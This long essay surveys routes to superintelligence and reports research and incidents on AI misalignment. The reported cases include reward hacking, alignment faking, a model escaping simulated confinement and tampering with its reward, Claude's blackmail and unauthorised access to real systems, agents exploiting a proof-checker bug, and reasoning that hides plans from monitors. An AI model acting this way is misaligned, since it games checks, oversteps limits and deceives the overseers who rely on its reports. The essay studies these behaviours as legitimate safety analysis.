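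But pretraining's 95% share depends on how one counts. If the proof were twice as long, its chance under random parameters might be 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and pretraining's share would rise to more than 97% with nothing else in the table changed. Many of the 156 bits go into producing English and algebra instead of gibberish. The difference a customer would notice comes from the last five bits, which raise the success rate from 1% to about 30%.

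The share is an even worse measure of influence on dispositions. Suppose that after pretraining, a model that could cheat on a task does so 10% of the time. Raising that to 90% takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, roughly a fiftieth of what pretraining contributed to the proof. Teaching a network what cheating is and how to do it takes a lot of information, but making it prefer cheating once it knows takes very little. Byrnes himself describes the later stages as favouring some of a model's existing patterns of behaviour over others, and that can change a model's character. His figures support the claim that models get most of their abilities from human text, but only experiments can show whether a few bits of reward can make a model ruthless.

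### Whether language models will scale

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, which uses the brain's learning methods, whether researchers discover them by studying brains or reinvent them. It would learn from reward and keep learning as it worked.

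He guesses that such an AI could reach human level with about the computing power of one gaming graphics card, and that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take zero to thirty person-years of research. If so, this version of the route would be very hard to foresee and even harder to govern, because there would be little warning and tens of thousands of groups around the world could build one.

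His main evidence is that the human cortex exists. It learned to do science and build rockets without evolving for either, so some learning method can do this, and nobody has yet worked out what it is. He answers the objection that someone would already have found such a profitable method by pointing out that people took surprisingly long to put wheels on suitcases. This shows that people can overlook a valuable idea, but it gives no reason to think that this one is simple, or that researchers will find it before language models make it unnecessary.

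Byrnes doesn't think people would be safe even if language models reached superintelligence first. In his 2026 essay, he argues that either language models will keep drawing their powers from imitation and never get far beyond what people already know, or somebody will change them so that they can, and the change will make them ruthless. He imagines millions of models in a sealed box with a virtual world to explore. To develop new sciences over thousands of years, as humanity did, they would have to keep changing their own parameters. With no human examples to guide them, they would have to judge by results which changes to keep, and the influence of human writing would fade over the centuries.

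A commenter on the essay replies that people also judge ideas by results when they invent things, without becoming ruthless. A good enough imitation of how people invent might also reproduce their restraint, and a model that began as an imitator might keep human-like goals even as it became better at pursuing them. Byrnes answers that models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between, at least not in a way that would carry over to an unfamiliar subject. The commenter also wonders whether clever adults who forgot everything after an hour could still invent things by taking obsessive notes. If they could, a language model's limited working memory might matter less than Byrnes thinks.

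This part of his case, like the abstraction barrier, looks weaker after the proofs of 2026. But the sealed box is meant to test for a new science built on other new sciences over many years, and a proof is not an example of that.

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objects to the idea of a sharp break. He agrees that two kinds of AI can differ greatly in how hard they are to align. But he expects developers who wanted more reward-driven systems to use language models as components, and he thinks many safety techniques would carry over, including feedback training and methods for inspecting a network's internals. He also expects a mediocre version of any new kind of AI to appear before a fully capable one. If he is right, people will get some warning and won't have to start safety work from scratch.

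Other optimists hope that a friendly model will always be there to choose among the plans that reinforcement learning makes possible and discard the harmful ones. Liron finds this more tempting than he used to. He once thought that an AI given any task would go to extremes to complete it, and was surprised that coding agents do long jobs well and then wait for the next instruction. He still objects that even if every developer starts with a friendly model in charge, other people may copy the powerful parts of the system without it. This worry is about who controls the technology, and it would remain even if Byrnes were wrong about dispositions.

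Byrnes and his critics disagree most about which technology is coming. They have less reason to disagree about language models, because both views imply that a model's dispositions depend on how much and how carefully its developers train it with rewards, a claim developers can test now.

### How misbehaviour spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate examples of insecure computer code, with no reward involved. Surprisingly, the models also began to behave badly in ways unrelated to code. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models said that humans should be enslaved, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A possible explanation is that a pretrained model has learned to write like many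 kinds of people, and that training on insecure code makes it more likely to write like someone who would produce such code on purpose.

Ordinary text can have effects of this kind too. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour originally came from internet writing that portrays AI as evil and eager to survive, and said it had removed the behaviour from newer models. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* describes preliminary work at Anthropic in which Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude tends to reward hack but contained no examples of it. The models' reward hacking increased or decreased depending on what the documents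 said.

This gives developers another way to shape a model, since they choose its training text. It also complicates Byrnes's account, because the human writing that he credits with making models decent includes many stories about murderous machines. Forecasting becomes harder too, because what people publish about AI can change how later models behave.

The experiments closest to Byrnes's worry use reward. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a pretrained model about ways to reward hack, through either invented documents or instructions in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic actually uses. As expected, the model learned to reward hack, but it also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious people and reason about malicious goals, though nobody had trained it to do so.

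Each of three measures prevented the wider damage: stopping the reward hacking itself, making the safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the shortcuts are acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model takes the same shortcuts and earns the same rewards, but because it has permission, it doesn't learn to be the kind of system that breaks rules. What a model learns from a reward therefore depends partly on how it understands what it is doing.

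Other researchers have had trouble getting such a dramatic result. In 2026, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on openly available models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters, using problems from programming contests. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models consistently learned to reward hack, but their wider misbehaviour was less consistent. The same post reports that models trained through reinforcement learning alone learned to reward hack without becoming severely misaligned. The documents that MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied beforehand may have contributed to their result, though differences in the models and tasks could also explain the difference.

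### Faulty tasks at one company

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the same problem in the training of commercial models. Anthropic found that faulty training tasks, which a model could cheat on or complete only by cheating, caused a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour.

In February 2026 Anthropic's staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. The habit had spread from some earlier tasks that did. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers, which earned it a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from a point before the model had learned these habits.

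By spring the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Some faulty tasks had stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed the automatic warnings about them as false alarms.

To see what would have happened without these checks, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real tasks that it knew models could cheat on. It then tested the model in simulations, with another language model simulating the outside world. The trained model broke out of its simulated confinement, attacked simulated computer systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, neither the same model before this training nor several models that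 Anthropic had released to the public behaved nearly as badly.

*training a misaligned reward seeker*, a research post about the experiment, reports no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the task in front of it. The model would do a great deal of harm for a high score, but anyone who knew how the task was scored could have made a good guess at what it would do. A model with long-term plans of its own would be much harder to predict.

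Neither side of the earlier argument explains all of these experiments. The insecure code experiment shows that imitation isn't reliably benign, and some models learned to reward hack without becoming broadly malicious, so learning from reward doesn't always make a system ruthless. But a model that had learned most of what it knew from human writing became willing to attack computers after training on 80 bad tasks. This supports Byrnes's worry about what reward can do even when it supplies little of the information a model learns.

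They are also the best evidence that people can steer this route. Developers changed how models behaved by fixing tasks, varying the safety training and altering a few lines of instructions. They were less able to predict behavior, since Anthropic learned about the notes to the reviewer only after the habit had formed. The company was also studying its own products, and it says cheating in training isn't the only cause of misalignment.

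### Whether written reasoning shows what a model will do

Leading models write out their reasoning before they act. They learned to reason from human text, so they write mostly in ordinary language, and people can read it to see why a model is about to do something. This recovers a little of the readability that Bostrom had hoped for, though how long it lasts depends on training.

Developers could make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its plans by rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself. Suppose a model writes that it plans to cheat, and training penalises it for writing this. The model might stop planning to cheat, or it might only stop mentioning the plan, and either change would reduce the penalty equally. Anthropic therefore tries hard not to train on written reasoning, but in 2026 it found that some training runs had done so accidentally because of incorrect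 settings in a complicated system. It has since added technical protections.

Other training may have a similar effect less directly. In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied OpenAI's o3 says that the model reasoned about how to get reward at the end of the reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable. The researcher thinks the most important question is how much later training undid this tendency and how much it only masked it, and says that so far training has "definitely not completely undone" it. If later training mainly removes the talk about reward, reading the model's reasoning will reassure people more than it should.

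A model's reasoning can also mislead readers when the model isn't hiding anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup error meant that they did. Anthropic's assessment, published in September 2026, found "biased reasoning", in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Someone reading the reasoning as it was produced might have seen a model that believed it was in an exercise. The month before the assessment was published, Anthropic still couldn't say whether the models had knowingly ignored the signs, and it was rerunning them in altered environments and inspecting their internal states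 to find out.

Researchers can study a model's motives without relying on what it writes. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, train versions of a model on different sets of documents to give them contrasting beliefs. If one version believes that graders reward a certain behaviour and another believes that they don't, and the two then behave differently, the model is probably seeking reward. If both behave alike, something else is driving the behaviour. This method tests what the model does, but it is slower than reading the model's written reasoning.

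AI models' written reasoning may become harder for people to use. Liron expects much more advanced AI to produce a thousand lines of thought at once in a strange, compressed language, so a person might need a lifetime to study a single decision. This is speculation, but training a model only on results doesn't require it to keep reasoning in good English.

### Two reports from October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did things it should not have, both in tests and in the company's own work. For example, it submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies, and worked around restrictions to reach data.

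Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effect and were much less serious than the incidents it disclosed in the summer, but it still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In most cases, Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. One would expect this from a system trained to finish tasks, even if it had no hostility to people. The examples can't show how common such behaviour is, but they show that a model can be friendly in conversation and still overstep when a task gets difficult.

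METR's review of Anthropic's safety case followed on 20 October. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls the risk low.

In the newer report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. If a model did have such misalignment, the company rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so its case depends heavily on that misalignment being absent. Part of the evidence for its absence is experience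 with earlier models, which is a good guide only if new models resemble them. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may detect tests more often than it thinks.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their best guess is that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. But they base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

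The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says it redacted nothing and no conclusions changed before publication. So the reviewers had an incomplete view but were free to criticise, and did. Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic also won't last. If the risk was low mainly because the models couldn't do enough damage, it will rise as they become more capable, unless alignment and safeguards improve at least as quickly.

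## From human-level AI to superintelligence

The path from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence partly determines how long developers have to improve their safeguards. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways: scaling up existing methods, finding new ones, organising many AI systems into groups, and having AI do the research that produces better AI. All four would normally count as building machine intelligence from scratch, but some are much easier to predict and control than others.

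### Scaling up current methods

Scaling means training larger models on more data, and giving trained models more computing power when they answer questions. The results have often followed approximate power laws, in which each tenfold increase in computing power reduces a model's prediction errors by roughly the same proportion. Forecasters can therefore fit a curve to past results and extend it. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling is the only one of the four pathways that allows this kind of forecast.

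Forecasters often work with effective compute, which counts better algorithms as though they were extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth as

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

where 1.5 is the improvement in computing power per dollar, 2.5 is the growth in spending on hardware, and 3 is the gain from algorithms that need less computation for the same result. They round this down to ten, which would mean a thousandfold increase in three years. But small disagreements about the factors add up. They also cite an estimate of six for algorithms, and over three years that would give growth of about 11,000-fold instead of 1,400-fold.

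The effect of the extra compute is harder to forecast. Capabilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, or they might rise by only a fixed amount with each tenfold increase. Developers may also run out of good human writing to train on later this decade, although simulations and model-written text could make up some of the shortage.

Scaling is also the easiest pathway to regulate, because it needs chips, electricity and large buildings. Governments can count these things and restrict who gets them.

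### New methods

Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that today's training methods, which produce a model with fixed parameters, are not enough even for human-level AGI. Many researchers are trying to extend these methods, for example by building models that keep learning after release. A paradigm shift would replace more of today's methods. Developers might begin training with rewards instead of text prediction, or use networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. The brain-like AI that Byrnes expects would be another paradigm shift.

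Genewein and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to predict these shifts or their effects. Even a smaller change in method can make a forecast wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the previous two years. The faster growth began around the time developers introduced reasoning models and turned more to reinforcement learning. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have greatly underestimated progress.

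People have few ways to steer a method that nobody has invented. They can choose which research to fund, and they can study limits that apply to any intelligent machine, but they can't test a new kind of AI until somebody has built at least a weak version of it.

### Groups of agents

A group of AI agents could outperform any single member because the agents can specialise and divide up work too large for one of them, as people do in a company or a research institute. Developers might design such a group, or one might form gradually as AI services buy and sell work among themselves. Genewein and colleagues point out that a fully automated corporation could have aims that differ from those of its members.

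AI groups would escape some of the limits on human organisations. Companies have layers of managers partly because a chief executive can't talk to ten thousand employees, which an AI chief executive almost could. But human groups do well partly because their members know different things, and nobody knows how far copies of one model can get the same benefit by each being given different instructions.

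Researchers have started looking for scaling laws for groups of AI agents, which would relate results to the number of agents, the cost of running them and how easily the task divides. Such laws could eventually make groups easier to forecast, but scientists generally understand complex systems of this kind poorly. People may have more success steering groups than forecasting them. Whoever sets up a group can decide which agents may communicate, what earns a reward, who checks the work and who can stop the group. If a group grows out of a market instead, there may be no one who can make all those decisions.

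### AI that improves AI

The most familiar form of recursive self-improvement is AI writing better code or designing better chips for its successors. AI can also produce data that later systems learn from. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself. It searched ahead to find better moves than it would have chosen without searching, then trained on those moves, so it kept improving while its basic code stayed the same. Specialisation could help too. If specialised agents need fewer resources to do their work, the group can use the resources it saves to run more agents, which can specialise further. Genewein and colleagues compare this to Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm all day.

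*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that AI can help with AI research, that better AI then helps more, and that the research can become autonomous enough to keep improving itself. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the others. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes promising results in coding and some other areas, but says the effect on the efficiency of leading AI research is unclear.

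This pathway has no precedent on which to base a forecast. Progress might accelerate sharply or soon slow down. A company can increase its number of artificial researchers twentyfold within hours by moving chips from other work. But those researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish, and factories can't build better chips as fast as the researchers can think.

They also need a way to tell whether a new system is better than the old one, which Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. If a test has a flaw, a process that keeps whatever scores highest will get better at exploiting the flaw. The faulty training tasks at Anthropic had this effect on a small scale. So people who can write good tests have considerable control over self-improvement. But the tests must cover abilities that their writers may not have, and must keep up with AI that changes quickly.

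### All four at once

Developers can pursue several pathways at once, and progress on one can speed up the others. More chips let a company run more artificial researchers, which may find better training methods. The resulting models can form more capable groups, and the groups' work can become training data for the next model. If scaling slows, developers will probably put more effort into new methods.

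Talking about "the" route from human-level AI to superintelligence is therefore misleading. Embryo selection and brain emulation are separate projects, but a single AI company can pursue all four of these pathways in the same week. A forecast based on scaling alone may be far too low if self-improvement adds to the gains from scaling. Restricting one pathway can also push effort into another. For example, a company that is barred from training a larger model has more reason to look for a better algorithm, and outsiders may not notice when it finds one.

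### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides self-improvement by what the AI improves. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data, which produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, and the better chips then run more and better AI. In the chip production loop, robots build and run chip factories, and even mine the raw materials, producing more chips and eventually better robots.

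The loops run at different speeds. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Fitting new technology into existing factories and making a large stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because AI companies can record their own work and use it as training data, whereas much of the chip industry's knowledge is held at other companies and passes from experienced researchers to apprentices. They expect chip production to come last because it needs advanced robots.

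Automating a loop gives progress an initial boost. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Let r be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Each new doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But if AI does the research, the same chips can now do twice as much of it. In this simple model,

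time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

which is less than 1 whenever r is greater than 1. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | 4 years | About 5,800 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 2.1 months |
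| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 2.2 months | 2 days |

The two-day figure is unrealistic while training takes months, and the model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments. Still, the evidence is consistent with both an explosion and a rapid slowdown, so Davidson and colleagues unsurprisingly put the chance of acceleration from software alone at only about 50%.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar condition, comparing how much each improvement helps later research with how much harder that research has become. Whether an intelligence explosion starts depends on this balance, not on a particular level of intelligence. An AI much smarter than people might not set one off if research had become very hard, even though a less capable AI might have done so while good ideas were still easy to find.

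Estimates of r from past data may also be too high, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Researchers who measured only the large run would credit the algorithm with a gain that also depended on having more chips, which a software explosion would not supply. Davidson thinks the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, but he wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

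If software alone isn't enough, the other loops could still produce an explosion later. Davidson and colleagues give rough estimates for three versions:

| Type of explosion | Work that AI has taken over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months | 50% | 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | AI and chip research | Many months | 75% | 10¹⁸ times |
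| Full-stack | AI research, chip research and chip production | Years | 90% | 10²³ times |

The probabilities exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war. The last column gives the growth possible before reaching physical limits, using only energy available on Earth. In recent years, a thousandfold increase has produced a jump about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship holds, software alone might provide four such jumps.

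Under these estimates, superintelligence could arrive within months of automated AI research, or only after years in which robots build mines, power stations and factories. Software might also improve a thousandfold and then stall until the hardware caught up. Bostrom used the term "fast takeoff" for AI going from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues consider this very unlikely because training a new model takes too long.

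### Who would hold power

A software explosion needs no new chips, so whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms can go ahead without anyone else's help. Davidson and colleagues expect this to happen in the United States, where most of the chips and leading companies are, and they think power could end up with one country or even one company. The project's leaders might then use their AI to carry out a coup.

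Faster progress makes this worse because it increases the value of a lead. If effective compute doubles every six months, a company six months ahead of its rival has twice as much. If it doubles every month, the same lead gives the company 64 times as much.

An AI-technology explosion would require cooperation from chipmakers and the companies that supply their machines, many of them in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The governments of those countries could withhold supplies or attach conditions. A full-stack explosion would also need mines, builders and power stations on a huge scale, which would give influence to many more countries, including China and the Gulf states. It would start slowly, so rivals would have time to respond.

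Power that is spread among countries isn't necessarily spread among their people. Davidson and colleagues suggest that authoritarian governments might have an advantage in a full-stack explosion, because they can approve industrial projects quickly and make their populations save more. The result could be several powerful governments with little accountability to anyone. Competition among them would still make it harder for a single group to take over the world, but it would also make it harder for governments to agree to stop.

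According to these estimates, the version that would concentrate power most is the least likely to accelerate, but it would come first. By the time governments knew whether software alone was enough for progress to accelerate, the leading company might already have a very large advantage.

### A single agent or many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that developers can automate the tasks of AI research one at a time, including proposing a design, running a test and reading the results. The whole process could then improve AI very quickly, even if no single system in it ever modified itself. Early accounts of an intelligence explosion often imagined one agent rewriting its own code instead, like Bostrom's seed AI.

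Drexler expects the products to be services, each with a limited job. One service would be to develop new services, so together they could do anything a general agent could. In his example, a superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its job would end once it had translated the text. It would have no use for a plan to gain resources or avoid being switched off. This fits the doubts about instrumental convergence, since a system with a small, finite task has much less reason to seek power than one whose goals cover the whole future.

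A system of services would also give people more ways to keep control. Developers could test each service thoroughly before release because it wouldn't keep changing afterwards. They could limit what information it received and have other services check its work. Drexler thinks it would be easy to prevent those services from colluding. He also argues that people can supervise how services affect the world without slowing basic research, because this happens outside the research loop. If he is right, two civilisations with equally capable AI could have very different amounts of control over it, depending on how they organised it.

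Drexler thinks services could still do harm. Criminals could use them, companies could make them addictive, and somebody could use them to build a dangerous agent. A badly organised set of services might also start to behave like an agent.

As of late 2026, he looks partly right. AI companies have automated their research piece by piece, with people and many tools working together, and most models still don't change their own parameters while customers use them. But he also argued that general agents would offer no compelling advantage over services, and companies now sell general models that work as agents on long tasks. Customers apparently like handing over a whole job without dividing it up. A limited task also doesn't guarantee limited behaviour, since Claude submitted forms on real government websites while trying to finish the job it had been given. If developers succeed in making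 models that keep learning after release, tests done before release will become less useful because the models can change afterwards.

### When agents influence one another

Like Drexler's services, a group of agents has many parts, but its members can make plans and persuade one another. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents learned of the bug and began to cheat in the same way. Some agents objected without being told to. They warned the others, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

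Paglieri and colleagues think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters. The cheats and the objectors were working on the same task, so an observer could not have predicted how each agent would behave from the task alone. The group's behaviour also depended on which agents could talk to each other and what they could do about a complaint. One case study can't show how often objectors would appear or whether they would hold out. Genewein and colleagues warn that an AI referee might itself be open to persuasion or join the cheats.

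Bad habits can spread through such a group faster than people can respond. Suppose one of 100 agents learns a trick, and every minute each agent that has learned it passes it to two others that haven't. After four minutes, 81 agents would have learned it, and a supervisor who checked the group every hour would be far too late to stop it. Good habits could spread in the same way if the agents had a reason to pass them on.

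A single agent is easier to watch, but the outcome depends entirely on its motives. Services require less trust in any one system, as long as their limits hold. A group could be safer than either if its members check one another, or more dangerous if they copy one another's mistakes, so it makes sense to test the group's rules as well as its members.

### Whether AI research is speeding up

Several companies now publish information about how much AI helps their research, and the evidence is mixed. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report that Google DeepMind published in October, found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production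 code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

In November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in its recent progress and quicker releases. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own. His remarks don't necessarily contradict the October finding. AI might contribute a great deal to each model without making research as a whole much faster, and releasing four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks need not mean four advances. The October finding deserves more weight because it comes from a formal assessment, though a company also has an interest in reporting that its research isn't accelerating beyond its control.

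AI could write most of the code without speeding up research much. One explanation, from the discussion of a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, is that faster coding lets a team test more ideas but doesn't make the ideas better. The work that AI can't do also limits the speedup. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and half on work that AI can't do. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a project takes 55% as long as before, so research is about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding could only double its speed.

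The evidence from Anthropic suggests more acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment by METR, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

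METR had unusually good access, but outsiders can't fully check its conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Staff opinion is not a good substitute for that evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of its own employees, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

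OpenAI has published a different measure, which is how well its models predict text after pretraining but before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 models tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The models' average penalty for poor predictions, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

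That is a striking change, but the data cover less than a year of one company's own code and don't show whether AI caused the change. The measure also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

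Based on these sources, AI is likely speeding up research in at least some leading companies, perhaps by as much as a factor of two. But people still guide most code changes at Google DeepMind, and nobody has published evidence that research can keep accelerating without them.

### Forecasts and rules based on compute

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). McCandlish said people often overestimate how much computing power Anthropic's training takes. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from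 using computing power more efficiently rather than from having more of it.

This makes AI progress harder to forecast from outside the companies. Analysts can estimate how many chips a company owns from sales figures and the size of its buildings, but they can't see its secret algorithms. The more progress depends on those algorithms, the less useful chip counts are for forecasting. Companies could help by publishing more. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which can help forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power among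 uses.

It also causes problems for laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned early on that governments were mostly assuming that larger pretraining runs would produce the most advanced AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. A rule that applied only from 10²⁶ training operations upward would not cover most of the Claude models of 2026.

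Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose a model with a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. In two years, it will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ if they become six times as efficient. A government could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then catch more and more models that used old methods and posed little danger. It could partly avoid this problem by testing what models can do, or by applying the rules to companies with very large stocks of chips, whatever the size of each training run.

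The kinds of training a rule limits can affect how companies build AI. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. If Byrnes is right about what rewards do to a model's motives, such a limit could slow AI development while making the models harder to trust.

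## Whether anyone can choose the route

Knowing that one route is safer is useful only if somebody can make it come first. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's existence, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against natural hazards or other technologies. This fits his view that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless progress stops, because they can still try to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones.

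The principle assumes that people can tell which technologies are protective, that they can change the order in which technologies arrive, and that rivals won't undo the change.

### Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones

Computer hardware shows how hard it can be to classify a technology. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks faster progress in hardware is probably bad. It brings machine intelligence sooner, lets people build it by brute force with less understanding, and helps small projects, which may care less about safety, to compete. But hardware also made the internet possible, which helped people who worry about AI find one another. Bostrom answers that existing computers are probably good enough for uses like that. The guide reports the objection that people in the 1960s may also have thought they had plenty of computing power, and they couldn't have foreseen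 what more of it would bring.

Some technologies are both protective and dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A narrower technology, such as a method for detecting deception in a model, may be easier to classify as one or the other. But Binder (2021) warns in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that giving safety techniques to selfish developers may not always reduce the risk, because they may accept bigger gambles than would be good for humanity. For example, a technique that cut the risk of a launch from 20% to 10% would do harm if it persuaded a company to launch a system it would otherwise have abandoned.

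### How long AI would have to wait

People can most easily change which of two technologies arrives first when both would otherwise arrive at about the same time. The human routes and AI are much further apart. Genewein and colleagues think human-level AGI may be possible within the next decade or less, while a child from an embryo selected today won't start work until the late 2040s and would probably gain only a few IQ points.

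Suppose scientists need ten years to develop a much stronger method of enhancement, and the enhanced children then need twenty years to grow up. The children would start work in about 2056. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2035, people would have to hold AI back for 21 years. More money might halve the time it takes to develop the method, but that would still leave 16 years. AI could help with the biology too, but it can't make children grow up faster. Brain emulation involves no childhood, but it also seems decades away. Either route could now come first only if AI progress stalled on its own or people held it back for a very long time.

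Holding AI back for that long would require restricting chips and research on algorithms as well as banning large training runs, because the same AI work gets cheaper every year.

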